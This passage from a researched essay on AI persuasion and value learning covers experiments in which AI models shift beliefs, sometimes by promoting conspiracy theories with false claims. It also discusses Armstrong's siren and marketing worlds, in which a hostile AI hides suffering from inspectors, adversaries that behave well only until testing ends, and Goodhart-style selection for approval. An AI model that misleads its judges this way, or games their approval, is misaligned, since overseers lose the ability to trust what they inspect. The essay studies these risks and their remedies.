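Most of these changes were reversible. After promoting a theory, the AI rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, and participants' belief in the theory dropped by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came in the same session, so this does not show whether people would give up such a belief as easily after holding it for months.

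Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, but left its debunking effect almost unchanged at 11.0 points. About 6% of its claims in favour of the theories were then clearly false, compared with 23% for the same model without the instruction. Those remaining falsehoods may explain the rest of the rise, but so could the AI's selective use of accurate facts.

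### Facts, profiles and rhetoric

Researchers have tested what makes these conversations work by changing one feature at a time. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that debunking remained effective when the AI disclosed its goal, wrote replies half as long, or sent a single tailored message instead of conversing. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without facts or evidence. The people whose beliefs changed most had received more factual argument, but not more storytelling, rapport or empathy.

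Political attitudes show a similar pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI model that tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. To measure the effect, the researchers compared these people's final agreement, on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

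The models received one of eight instructions at random. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that work through a person's values or experience did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral outlook, and deep canvassing draws on personal experience and sympathetic listening. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This correlation does not prove that the claims caused the extra persuasion, but it fits the conspiracy results.

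Using information about each participant to personalise the AI's arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting attitude and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender, party and ideology. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Even without a profile, an AI in conversation can respond to what the person has just said, but the experiment did not establish how much this adds to its persuasiveness.

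Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model, the kind of model developers use to learn human preferences, to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the AI wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average.

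The AI was usually less accurate when it was more persuasive. Across all models, 81% of claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model also slightly increased the share of inaccurate claims. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since one model that was told to make information up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims quickly may run short of true ones. Whatever the cause, the AI that is best at changing a judge's mind also tends to misinform them more.

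### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people who had good reason to try hard to persuade. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The first three studies concerned ten British policy questions, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared in advance on paid time, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

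| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. None of the researchers' estimates of an individual human's persuasiveness exceeded the average for AI. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

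The AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on the length and speed of its replies. It sent 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead disappeared. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell about half as much. The number of claims could account for much of the AI's advantage, since the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans after controlling for it.

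People were poor at checking those claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied, and false claims contributed as much as true ones to people's feeling that they had learned something. When developers use ratings to train AI, a judge who rates an answer as informative may therefore be responding to how many claims it makes rather than whether they are true.

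A fourth study measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a company that had raised money for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, including emotional ones, so it is unclear from their ratings which technique worked. Success at changing attitudes may not predict success at changing behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an AI's effects on the two were unrelated, and in which conversations dense with information were less effective at prompting political action.

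### Decay, repetition and reliance

Most of the change in attitudes fades. One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. For the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. The AI's remaining effect on attitudes suggests that participants had not just been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since few people would keep that up for ten months.

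This decay offers little protection to a system that learns from ratings. Chatbot developers often collect a rating at the end of a conversation, when the effect of persuasion is strongest. If the rating goes into the training data, it stays there even after the person has changed their mind back.

Repeated contact could also make up for the decay, although none of these experiments tests this. Participants in the 2026 studies could return for several sessions, but within a study each session was about a different issue. Suppose that every conversation adds *d* points and that a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total approaches

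*d* + *dr* + *dr*² + … = *d* / (1 − *r*).

If each conversation shifts a person's attitude by 10 points and 40% of the shift survives from month to month, monthly conversations would hold the attitude about 17 points from where it began. This estimate assumes that each conversation adds as much as the first. Someone who hears the same facts again may hardly move, while someone who talks to an AI every day may forget much less between conversations.

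The effects of flattery and emotional reliance are harder to assess from this evidence. In the 2026 studies, human persuaders did no better with stories, shared values or careful listening than with facts, and *Just the Facts* found no advantage for rapport or empathy. These results show that warmth adds little in a single short conversation with a stranger, but they do not cover someone who has confided in the same chatbot for a year, depends on it for comfort and would hate to disappoint it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. The conspiracy experiments also hint at why flattery might work, because people gained more trust in AI when it supported a theory they found half-plausible than when it challenged them, even though the supportive version made more false claims.

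### Beliefs, attitudes and values compared

The evidence is strongest for beliefs. One conversation with an AI can raise or lower belief in a particular theory by about 12 points, and a correction soon afterwards can undo the rise. The immediate effects on attitudes to single issues are similar in size, and researchers have measured how they fade. Factual claims seem to drive these changes, so most people who shifted had probably learned something about the policy or been misled about it, rather than changed what they want from policy in general. No one has confirmed this directly, because the experiments did not ask participants about their general values before and after.

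The evidence on deeper commitments is indirect. When the AI promoted one conspiracy theory, belief in others also rose slightly, so its influence can spread beyond the topic of conversation. But Strandberg and colleagues cite a large study in which people's party loyalties stayed the same over almost four decades, despite all the persuasion voters faced. Party loyalty is not a value, but it is the sort of commitment that a single conversation is unlikely to change. This record is only a rough guide to the future, because past human persuaders did not have an AI's speed or patience.

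### The dispute over superpersuasion

Superpersuasion is the ability to change minds far more effectively than any human can. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives several reasons to expect it from AI. An AI can draft many replies and choose the most effective. It never tires, has no reputation to lose, and can learn from more conversations than any human will ever have. It can also contact someone as often as is most effective.

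Some of these predictions have held up better than others. AI models have already beaten expert humans in text conversations, apparently mainly because they can supply so much information in a short time. Tirelessness doesn't explain the result, since the human persuaders showed no sign of fatigue. Choosing among many drafts has brought modest gains, although Hackenburg and colleagues think a less restricted version of their method would do better. They estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points of persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released some months apart, differed by 3.5 points because of how OpenAI trained them, so progress does not depend on size alone.

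Sceptics have good reasons to expect AI to be less persuasive outside paid experiments. The participants had agreed to read long political messages from a stranger, which most people have neither the time nor the interest to do. An AI can deliver only as many facts as a person is willing to read. For mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. Some theories of communication also hold that human psychology limits how far anyone can be persuaded. The most persuasive combination identified in the 2025 experiments had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and newer models in the 2026 experiments averaged about 14. The comparison is loose because the issues differed, but it gives no sign of a sudden leap in persuasiveness.

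People might also learn to distrust arguments from AI, but so far studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-generated weakens it. Lack of interest in politics also doesn't protect the users who matter most for value learning, because they come to an assistant of their own accord, often about things they care about, and may return every day. The 2026 experiments support the claim that AI is better than expert humans at shifting opinions in a single text conversation. The stronger claim that an AI could lead almost anyone to adopt almost any value goes far beyond what researchers have measured. Ruling it out would require studies that follow the same people's values through months of ordinary use.

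## Enthusiasm for imagined futures and the search for futures that win approval

People can come to approve of something without anyone arguing for it. If they imagine a possible future in enough detail, it may start to attract them, and their earlier objections may weaken or disappear. This matters for value learning because an AI system could search for the possible future that people will approve of most on inspection, and that future may not be a good one to live in.

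### A better world designed to offend its author

In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky described a change of this kind in himself. He uses "eutopia" for a future that is truly good, unlike the safe, dull utopias of literature. The essay begins with the idea that a clever person from the 18th century, such as Benjamin Franklin, might agree that life has improved and still find the present amazing, disgusting and frightening. A good future should therefore shock people living now. Yudkowsky wanted to set a story in one, but he felt it would be self-indulgent to invent a world that confirmed his own opinions. So he added every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him, though he never made the world worse on purpose.

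One of these ideas was to get rid of science textbooks. In the imagined world, it is rude to talk about science in public, just as it is rude to tell someone how a film ends. Yudkowsky had always loved the idea that science is humankind's public knowledge. But when he put all the offensive ideas together, the result seemed better to him than any future he had seriously proposed. He began to think that textbooks might only take the fun out of science. Competition between people had appalled him as a zero-sum game, but now he thought it might be a legitimate motive. He also began to worry about peace, democracy and market economies.

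He had objected to these changes before imagining the world, but no longer fully held those objections afterwards. He hadn't come across any new evidence about how people learn science, although imagining the world may have brought to mind reasons he had overlooked. He was suspicious of this change in his view. He wrote that resisting the pull took serious effort, and he guessed that an imagined world is more of a trap when it fits one person too well. He also denied that a shocking idea must be right, since most possible changes would make things worse. He tried to invent a second world with the same effect but couldn't. Even so, he ended up leaning towards a "loud and scary Future", as long as nobody in it died permanently.

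A few days later Yudkowsky warned his readers not to spend much time imagining pleasant futures. He wrote that people cannot live in them, and that the contrast can drain the emotional energy from their actual lives, especially just after a blow. He recommended keeping a vague hope for the future and comparing the present with the past to see how far humanity has come. His warning is mostly about motivation, since someone can lose interest in their present life because of a daydream without changing their mind about what is good.

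In the comments on the original essay, the economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky's suspicion. Hanson argued that if a world that violated Yudkowsky's abstract principles turned out to be surprisingly attractive, that was evidence against the principles. Yudkowsky replied that he had taken it that way.

Whether Hanson is right depends on how likely the attraction would have been if the old objections were sound. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky had an 80% chance of being attracted to a world without textbooks if his objection to it was mistaken, and a 40% chance if it was correct. Feeling attracted then doubles the odds that he was mistaken. But if he had gone through thousands of imagined worlds and kept the most attractive, he would almost certainly have felt attracted either way, so the feeling would have been almost no evidence. Yudkowsky chose his ideas because they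 offended him and seemed arguably good, so Hanson's point has some force here, though much less when someone has selected a future for its appeal.

Yudkowsky's account of his own daydream is weak evidence about people in general. One reader who accepted his invitation to invent a shocking future described a strict brotherhood that controls every moment of its members' lives and whips them for failures. The reader was alarmed to find the idea incredibly appealing. This shows that Yudkowsky was not alone in reacting this way, but readers who felt no such appeal had little reason to comment.

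Experiments on fiction offer some indirect support. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock reported in 2000 that readers who experienced more "transportation", or absorption in a story, tended to hold beliefs closer to those the story implied. Later meta-analyses found the same association. Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who already share a story's outlook may become absorbed in it more easily. The readers were also responding to other people's stories, usually set in a recognisable present. The research makes Yudkowsky's report more believable, but it does not show that imagining a better world will lead someone to give up a firmly held principle, or how long such a change would last. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, telling stories worked no better than giving facts.

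### Siren worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, argued in 2014 that an unlimited search for the future people most approve of is very dangerous. He had in mind schemes like Paul Christiano's indirect normativity, which would define an AI's goal by what an idealised process of human reflection would conclude.

Suppose people can inspect detailed descriptions of possible futures, and whichever one they approve will come about exactly as described. Armstrong calls everything that decides their verdict the "inspection criteria". These include the inspectors' values, how they explore a world, which statistics they ask for, and any clever plans for finding out what is really going on. A whole future is far more complicated than these criteria, so the inspectors leave most of it unexamined.

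Now suppose that a hostile superintelligent AI proposes the futures. Its operators have confined it so well that it must honestly carry out whatever plan they choose and can do harm only by choosing which worlds to show them. Its best strategy is to design a world that passes every inspection while containing as much suffering as possible in the places nobody checks. Armstrong uses the term "siren world" for a possible future that looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible features.

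He imagined how such a world might win over a sceptical inspector. At first it looks complicated, wrong and frightening, but also intriguing. As the inspector looks closer, they find that it confirms their half-formed ideas about the good life. Every doubt leads to an insight that resolves it, and they come away believing that they understand their own values better. Yudkowsky's experience with the world without textbooks was similar, although nobody had designed that world to trap him.

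The inspector is a misled judge with respect to the hidden suffering. If the inspection has also changed their idea of what is good, they are an altered judge as well.

Armstrong needed the hostile AI only to show that siren worlds are possible. If an AI could design such a world, then that world is one of the possible futures, and a search through all of them will eventually reach it, even if whoever runs the search has good intentions.

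### Marketing worlds

Armstrong himself considered an optimistic reply, that it is probably easier to make people happy than to make them miserable and hide it, since hiding the misery takes extra machinery. If so, good worlds that are also very attractive might far outnumber siren worlds, and a search would be more likely to end at a good one.

Armstrong answered that the highest scores would go to marketing worlds, which are possible futures optimised to win the inspector's approval, whether or not they are good. A marketing world need not conceal anything evil. A world whose people did nothing but announce their happiness to any possible observer would score higher than a good world, where people have more worthwhile things to do.

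He illustrated this with two superintelligences competing for the approval of a human observer. One looks after a group of independent, happy people and does not force them to do anything. The other controls human-like puppets and can make them do anything or appear to feel anything, and the observer cannot tell that they are puppets. If both superintelligences know what scale the observer will use, the one with the puppets can get the higher score by faking a whole world, much as a machine told to make people smile could fake the smiles.

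Extra checks do not automatically solve the problem. If people filter the candidates with a statistical summary, run automated tests on those that remain and look at the finalists, the search will favour worlds that do well at all three stages, because each is part of the inspection criteria. Better checks can still make a false impression harder to produce, and if that became harder than making a good world, the top-ranked world would be good. Armstrong thought that criteria this good would already amount to a solution to the problem of specifying human values.

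### How large a search is safe

Armstrong's argument is about searches that go too far, and he thought smaller ones could be safe. Replying to a reader, he supposed that 1 world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. In his example, people draw some number of worlds at random and choose the one with the highest score. That will be a siren or marketing world if the sample contains one, and otherwise an acceptable world if there is one.

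| Worlds drawn | Expected acceptable worlds | Expected siren or marketing worlds | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹⁹ | 0.1 | 10⁻²¹ | An unacceptable world (about 90%) |
| 10¹⁰² | 100 | 10⁻¹⁸ | An acceptable world |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | An acceptable world |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 | A siren or marketing world (about 63%) |
| 10¹²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 100,000 | A siren or marketing world, almost certainly |

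Searching 10¹¹⁰ worlds is almost perfectly safe, but searching 10¹²⁵ is almost certain to fail, even though it turns up far more acceptable worlds. Armstrong suggested searching about 10¹⁰¹ or 10¹⁰² worlds.

The reader correctly objected that a smaller search does not change the proportions. A sample of any size contains, on average, one siren or marketing world for every 10²⁰ acceptable ones. The danger therefore comes from choosing the highest-scoring world from a large sample. If people instead chose at random from the acceptable-looking worlds, the chance of a bad choice would be about 1 in 10²⁰, however many they drew.

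Armstrong made the rates up, and nobody knows the real ones. If siren and marketing worlds were more common than acceptable ones, a search of any size would be unsafe. Nobody could examine 10¹¹⁰ worlds one by one, but a capable optimiser can start from one design and keep changing it in whichever direction raises the score, and so reach worlds that a random search would almost never find. The figures are therefore best read as a measure of how strongly the system selects for approval.

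Armstrong also suggested restricting the search to realistic options. Suppose that humanity faces 25 important yes-or-no decisions, such as which of 25 AIs to switch on or which charities to support. These decisions lead to 2²⁵ possible futures, or about 33 million. Armstrong expected some of them to be acceptable because they follow from choices that people already think important, whereas 33 million worlds drawn at random would have almost no chance of including an acceptable one at the rates above. The restricted set is also small enough that it probably contains no marketing world, provided that none of the 25 AIs is itself built to maximise people's approval.

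Another comment explained why this might work. Realistic futures are ones that people might bring about, and people act on their values, so the list already contains information about what they want. The list is good because of that information, not because it is short. A short list drawn up by an advertising agency, or by an AI trained on ratings, would be less safe.

### When selecting for approval still helps

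The most persistent critic among the commenters questioned the step from "people might choose a bad world" to "they probably will". If approval and true value are unrelated among the worlds that pass a basic standard, the most approved world is, on average, no worse than one picked at random from them. Inspectors choose criteria they think are related to value, so selecting for approval should usually do better than picking at random.

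A simple model helps to settle when this is right. As before, let a world's score be *J* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is its true value and *E* is now its appeal, the part of the score that it does not deserve. Both average zero over all the candidates. If *V* and *E* are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), the expected true value of a world with score *s* is

*s* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)),

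where var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity differs between worlds. If value and appeal vary equally, half of a high score is real. If appeal has nine times the variance of value, only a tenth of it is. In both cases a higher score still means a better world on average. With equal variances, the highest-scoring of 1,000 worlds has a true value about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and the highest-scoring of a million about 3.4. Someone who could select directly for true value would get 3.2 and 4.9.

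So in this version of the model, selecting futures by approval is inefficient but still favours better ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more generally that if the error is independent of the true value and extreme errors are rare enough, demanding an ever higher score raises the expected true value without limit, as long as true value itself has no upper limit.

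### When appeal has heavy tails

The result changes if appeal has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has heavy tails, while human height has light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as average.

A world with a score of 10 could have a value of 5 and an appeal of 5, or a value of 0 and an appeal of 10. If value and appeal are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two moderately rare events are together much less rare than one extreme event. If the probability of appeal *x* instead falls only as 1/*x*⁴ when *x* is large, a value of 0 with an appeal of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split, so a very high score indicates very high appeal and little else.

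Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the average of all the candidates as the required score rises. In this limit, which they call catastrophic Goodhart, selection raises only the error. How bad this is depends on the average candidate. For a chatbot, the average reply is what the untrained system would have said anyway. If the candidates are all possible worlds, the average one is probably lifeless.

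The gains from stricter selection can disappear early. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a score made by adding heavy-tailed error to a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection on the score becomes stricter, the expected true value first rises, then falls sharply back to the average. The paper derives a rough guide to when selection becomes counterproductive. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9 over all candidates, it is unwise to select more strictly than about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Inspectors who know only that their approval usually tracks quality have nowhere near enough evidence to assume a correlation that high. The guide applies to this combination of distributions, and when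 true value also has heavy tails, the decline can start much later.

Whether human approval has heavy tails is an open question. Kwa and colleagues looked for them in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and used an automated attack to look for texts with extreme scores. Most of the distributions were close to normal, and the attack found nothing extreme enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart. But the models were small, and no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the length they tested. In the persuasion experiments, choosing the best of about a dozen replies brought only modest gains, but a dozen is too few to reveal a heavy tail.

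These results are puzzling because Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that training hard against a reward model should be safe if its errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet earlier experiments by other researchers found that too much of this training lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors are not independent of quality. If so, the shape of the tails matters less than which outcomes the reward model misjudges.

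### How selection can do harm

If *V* and *E* are independent, selecting for a high score may bring no benefit, but it cannot make the expected true value lower than average. Selection does worse than a random choice only if appeal tends to go with low value. This can happen because the two compete for the same resources, because bad worlds are the easiest to misjudge, or because someone has arranged it.

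Competition for resources is the easiest case to calculate. Let *a* be the variance of true value, *b* the variance of appeal, and *c* their covariance, which is negative if appeal tends to be high where value is low. For normal distributions, the expected true value of a world with score *s* is

*s* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The table shows what each extra point of score is worth when *a* = 1.

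| Variance of appeal (*b*) | Covariance (*c*) | Expected true value per point of score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 9 | −0.5 | 0.06 |
| 9 | −2 | −0.17 |

In the last row, a world gains on average two points of appeal for each point of true value it gives up. Its score rises by one, so selection favours giving up true value. A mild trade-off, as in the third row, only reduces the benefit of selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same ratio for all options above a high threshold, assuming that true value varies more than the error. That assumption rules out harm because it keeps *a* + *c* above zero. It is reasonable for an honest survey, but not when a designer can alter appearances much more easily than reality.

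*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for objectives that leave something out. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, resources are limited, and the AI's objective includes only some of those features. Under conditions the paper specifies exactly, optimising any such objective indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad, because the AI keeps taking resources from the features it omits. The result depends on scarcity. If there is plenty of waste to eliminate, the AI can improve the features in its objective for some time without taking anything from the others.

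One commenter on Armstrong's argument made the same point about limited room for improvement. In an ordinary collection of worlds, those that seem good tend to be good. As a world approaches the best possible, real improvements become harder to find while exploiting a human bias stays about as easy, so raising the score further means creating false impressions. The commenter added that the world that seems best could still be very good, though well short of the best possible.

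Selection can cause harm without an explicit trade-off if the worst outcomes are also the hardest to judge. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the inspectors' errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but extreme errors are more common when the outcome is worse. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value falls without limit, because the highest scores come from the outcomes with the most extreme errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which large errors occur mostly with low values and strict selection drives true value to its minimum. In their example, true value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so knowing that errors have light tails is little reassurance unless one also knows how they relate to value.

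El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system, a program that chooses content for a user. The user has a fixed underlying taste, but the preference they express drifts towards whatever they have been watching. The researchers estimated how well each of 100,000 versions of the recommender would satisfy the user, but their estimate understated how quickly the preference drifts. Estimated and actual scores had a correlation of 0.8 across all versions. However, the version with the highest estimate was estimated to score 61,099 and actually scored 986, while the best available version would have scored 56,539. The researchers do not claim that this toy example proves much about real platforms. They count the user as satisfied when the content matches the drifted preference, so the simulation does not address whether the drift itself is bad.

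A hostile designer deliberately puts the terrible features where the inspectors will not look. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as a separate, adversarial form of Goodhart's law and explains why testing may not reveal it. An adversary has reason to behave well until the tests are over, and an adversary that the search itself produces will not appear until the search is powerful. A series of safe small searches is therefore weak evidence that a much larger one will be safe.

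The model supports a narrower claim than Armstrong's. Strict selection for approval always wastes some effort on appeal, and with heavy tails it can waste nearly all of it. The result is worse than a random choice only if highly appealing futures tend to have low value. Armstrong gives good reason to expect this at the extreme, since a world built entirely to impress would devote no resources to the people in it. We don't know how strict the selection has to be before this happens.

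### The most cat-like cat

One reader proposed testing the argument on image classifiers, programs that recognise objects in pictures. Researchers can search for the image that a classifier scores highest as a cat. If that image looks like a good cat to people, the future that scores highest on a learned model of human values might also be good. Another reader, who had seen such images, reported that they usually look like mutant cats with three faces and five eyes.

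The comparison shows how a measure can work well on ordinary cases and fail on extreme ones. The classifier was trained on photographs in which more visible cat features usually meant a clearer picture of a cat, and it learned nothing from them about five eyes being too many. A model of human approval trained on ordinary lives could make the same kind of mistake about very unusual ones.

These images are only an analogy, because a strange picture of a cat harms nobody and we can't infer from them how often a highly approved future would be terrible. A classifier stays fixed during the search, whereas a human inspector can learn, notice something odd and ask for another look. That may make people harder to fool, but it also means that what they see can change their values.

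### Searching less hard

If the danger comes from the extreme end of the ranking, one remedy is satisficing, which means accepting anything that is good enough. In Armstrong's version, people define an acceptable world as one they would judge to be "really great" and then pick at random from the worlds that qualify. Siren and marketing worlds qualify too, but ordinary good worlds vastly outnumber them if his assumptions about the rates hold.

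The system must choose at random among the acceptable worlds, because if it were free to choose any of them, it could choose the highest-scoring one. The standard also has to stay moderate. Kwa and colleagues point out that their model of selection, which keeps everything above a threshold, could describe a satisficer that picks at random from what it keeps. Their result for heavy-tailed errors therefore also applies to satisficers, and a very demanding standard brings back the problem that satisficing was meant to avoid. The drawback of a moderate standard is that people usually end up with a world that is merely acceptable when much better ones were possible.

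Another reader suggested going through the worlds in random order and taking the first acceptable one, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than fixing the size of the search in advance. This is equivalent to choosing at random among the acceptable worlds, so at his rates the chance of getting a siren or marketing world is about 1 in 10²⁰. Nobody needs to know those rates to decide when to stop. But the order has to be random, because if the system being tested writes the list, it can put a siren world first.

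Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the idea more precise. The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option under some trusted way of choosing, such as imitating a human. The system ranks the options by score and samples from the top fraction *q* of that distribution, keeping the options' relative probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines this formally. An option with base probability *P*(*x*) is chosen with probability *P*(*x*)/*q* if its score is above the cut-off and never if it is below. Options exactly at the cut-off share the remaining probability.

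This definition guarantees that no option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would have been. A system that samples from the top 1% can do at most 100 times the expected harm of the trusted way of choosing, however badly the score misjudges the options. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The choice is very likely safe even though nobody has checked each apple, whereas someone who optimises as hard as possible might choose only from bad ones.

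In Armstrong's example, a quantiliser samples from the top fraction *q* of worlds. If *q* is 10⁻¹¹⁰, it has a 1 in 10 billion chance of picking a siren or marketing world. The chance rises to 10% at 10⁻¹¹⁹, and at 10⁻¹²⁵ it is certain to pick one. A larger *q* makes these worlds rarer in the sample, but at 10⁻⁹⁸ about 99% of the sampled worlds are not even acceptable. The designer has to choose *q* without knowing how common acceptable, siren and marketing worlds are, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a system could set its own threshold as it learns.

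The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Human behaviour is a natural candidate, but it contains very few examples of the ambitious plans people would want a superintelligent AI for. Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If a system separately samples from the top 10% at each of six steps, a harmful sequence can become up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution.

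Chatbot developers already use a different restraint, penalising the system for departing from the behaviour of the model it started from. The penalty depends on the KL divergence, an average measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the reward has heavy tails. The system can very rarely produce an answer with an enormous score and otherwise behave normally, which raises its average reward by any amount for almost no penalty, with no gain in true value. Quantilisation blocks this strategy because it limits how much the probability of any answer can increase. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward also prevents the problem. But a cap removes real information when outcomes have heavy tails, as in share trading, where a system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

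Better measurement could reduce the need for restraint. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal. If each inspector's error has nine times the variance of true value, true value accounts for 10% of an extreme score from one inspector, but about 36% of an extreme average score from five independent inspectors. The benefit disappears if the same features fool all five, and people who share a culture or biology probably share many weaknesses.

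All these restraints give up some performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, judges that optimising less strongly would restrict a system's planning across the board, and does not expect the gain in safety to justify this. The paper is more hopeful about limiting how far ahead a system plans. Developers would train the system on people's approval of its proposed steps and never reward it for results beyond a short horizon, so it would not learn elaborate schemes whose benefits come later. Experiments with language models have shown that this can prevent some forms of multi-step cheating. But the system would still benefit from proposing steps that look better than they are, so a short horizon does not protect people from a proposal that wins them over immediately.

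## Telling a corrected judgement from a corrupted one

Even if a system searches for approval gently, its designers have to decide which approvals to believe. Under the strictest rule, they would trust only what people thought before anyone influenced them. Every prior objection, meaning a reason against an outcome that the person held before the influence but not after it, would then count permanently. This would protect people from corruption but also block moral learning. Many people who once objected to freeing slaves or letting women vote dropped those objections for good reasons.

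Some researchers have proposed treating every intentional influence by an AI on a person as manipulation, which is close to the strict rule. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a program for ordering maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't. A student can also ask for this influence.

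People also have no uninfluenced judgement to fall back on. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, even though the two figures give the same information.

### What counts as manipulation

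Rejecting only those judgements that result from manipulation is difficult, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar dispute among researchers over how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) discusses several accounts and finds counterexamples to each.

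On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked the way people imagine. Taken literally, this account excludes guilt trips, which seem manipulative even though they give their targets plenty to think about. Broadening it to cover every non-rational influence would wrongly include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

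A related account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits misdirection and gaslighting, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parent knows what is going on and may give in anyway.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation. On this account, the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or a fixation on something irrelevant. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous without cause. Peer pressure is a counterexample, since a boy who smokes to keep his friends may be right that he would lose them if he refused.

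Other philosophers see manipulation as pressure that is stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. A doctor applies this kind of pressure when he lets a patient know he will be upset if she refuses a drug. This account covers peer pressure and nagging but not Iago's manipulation of Othello, which relies on deceit.

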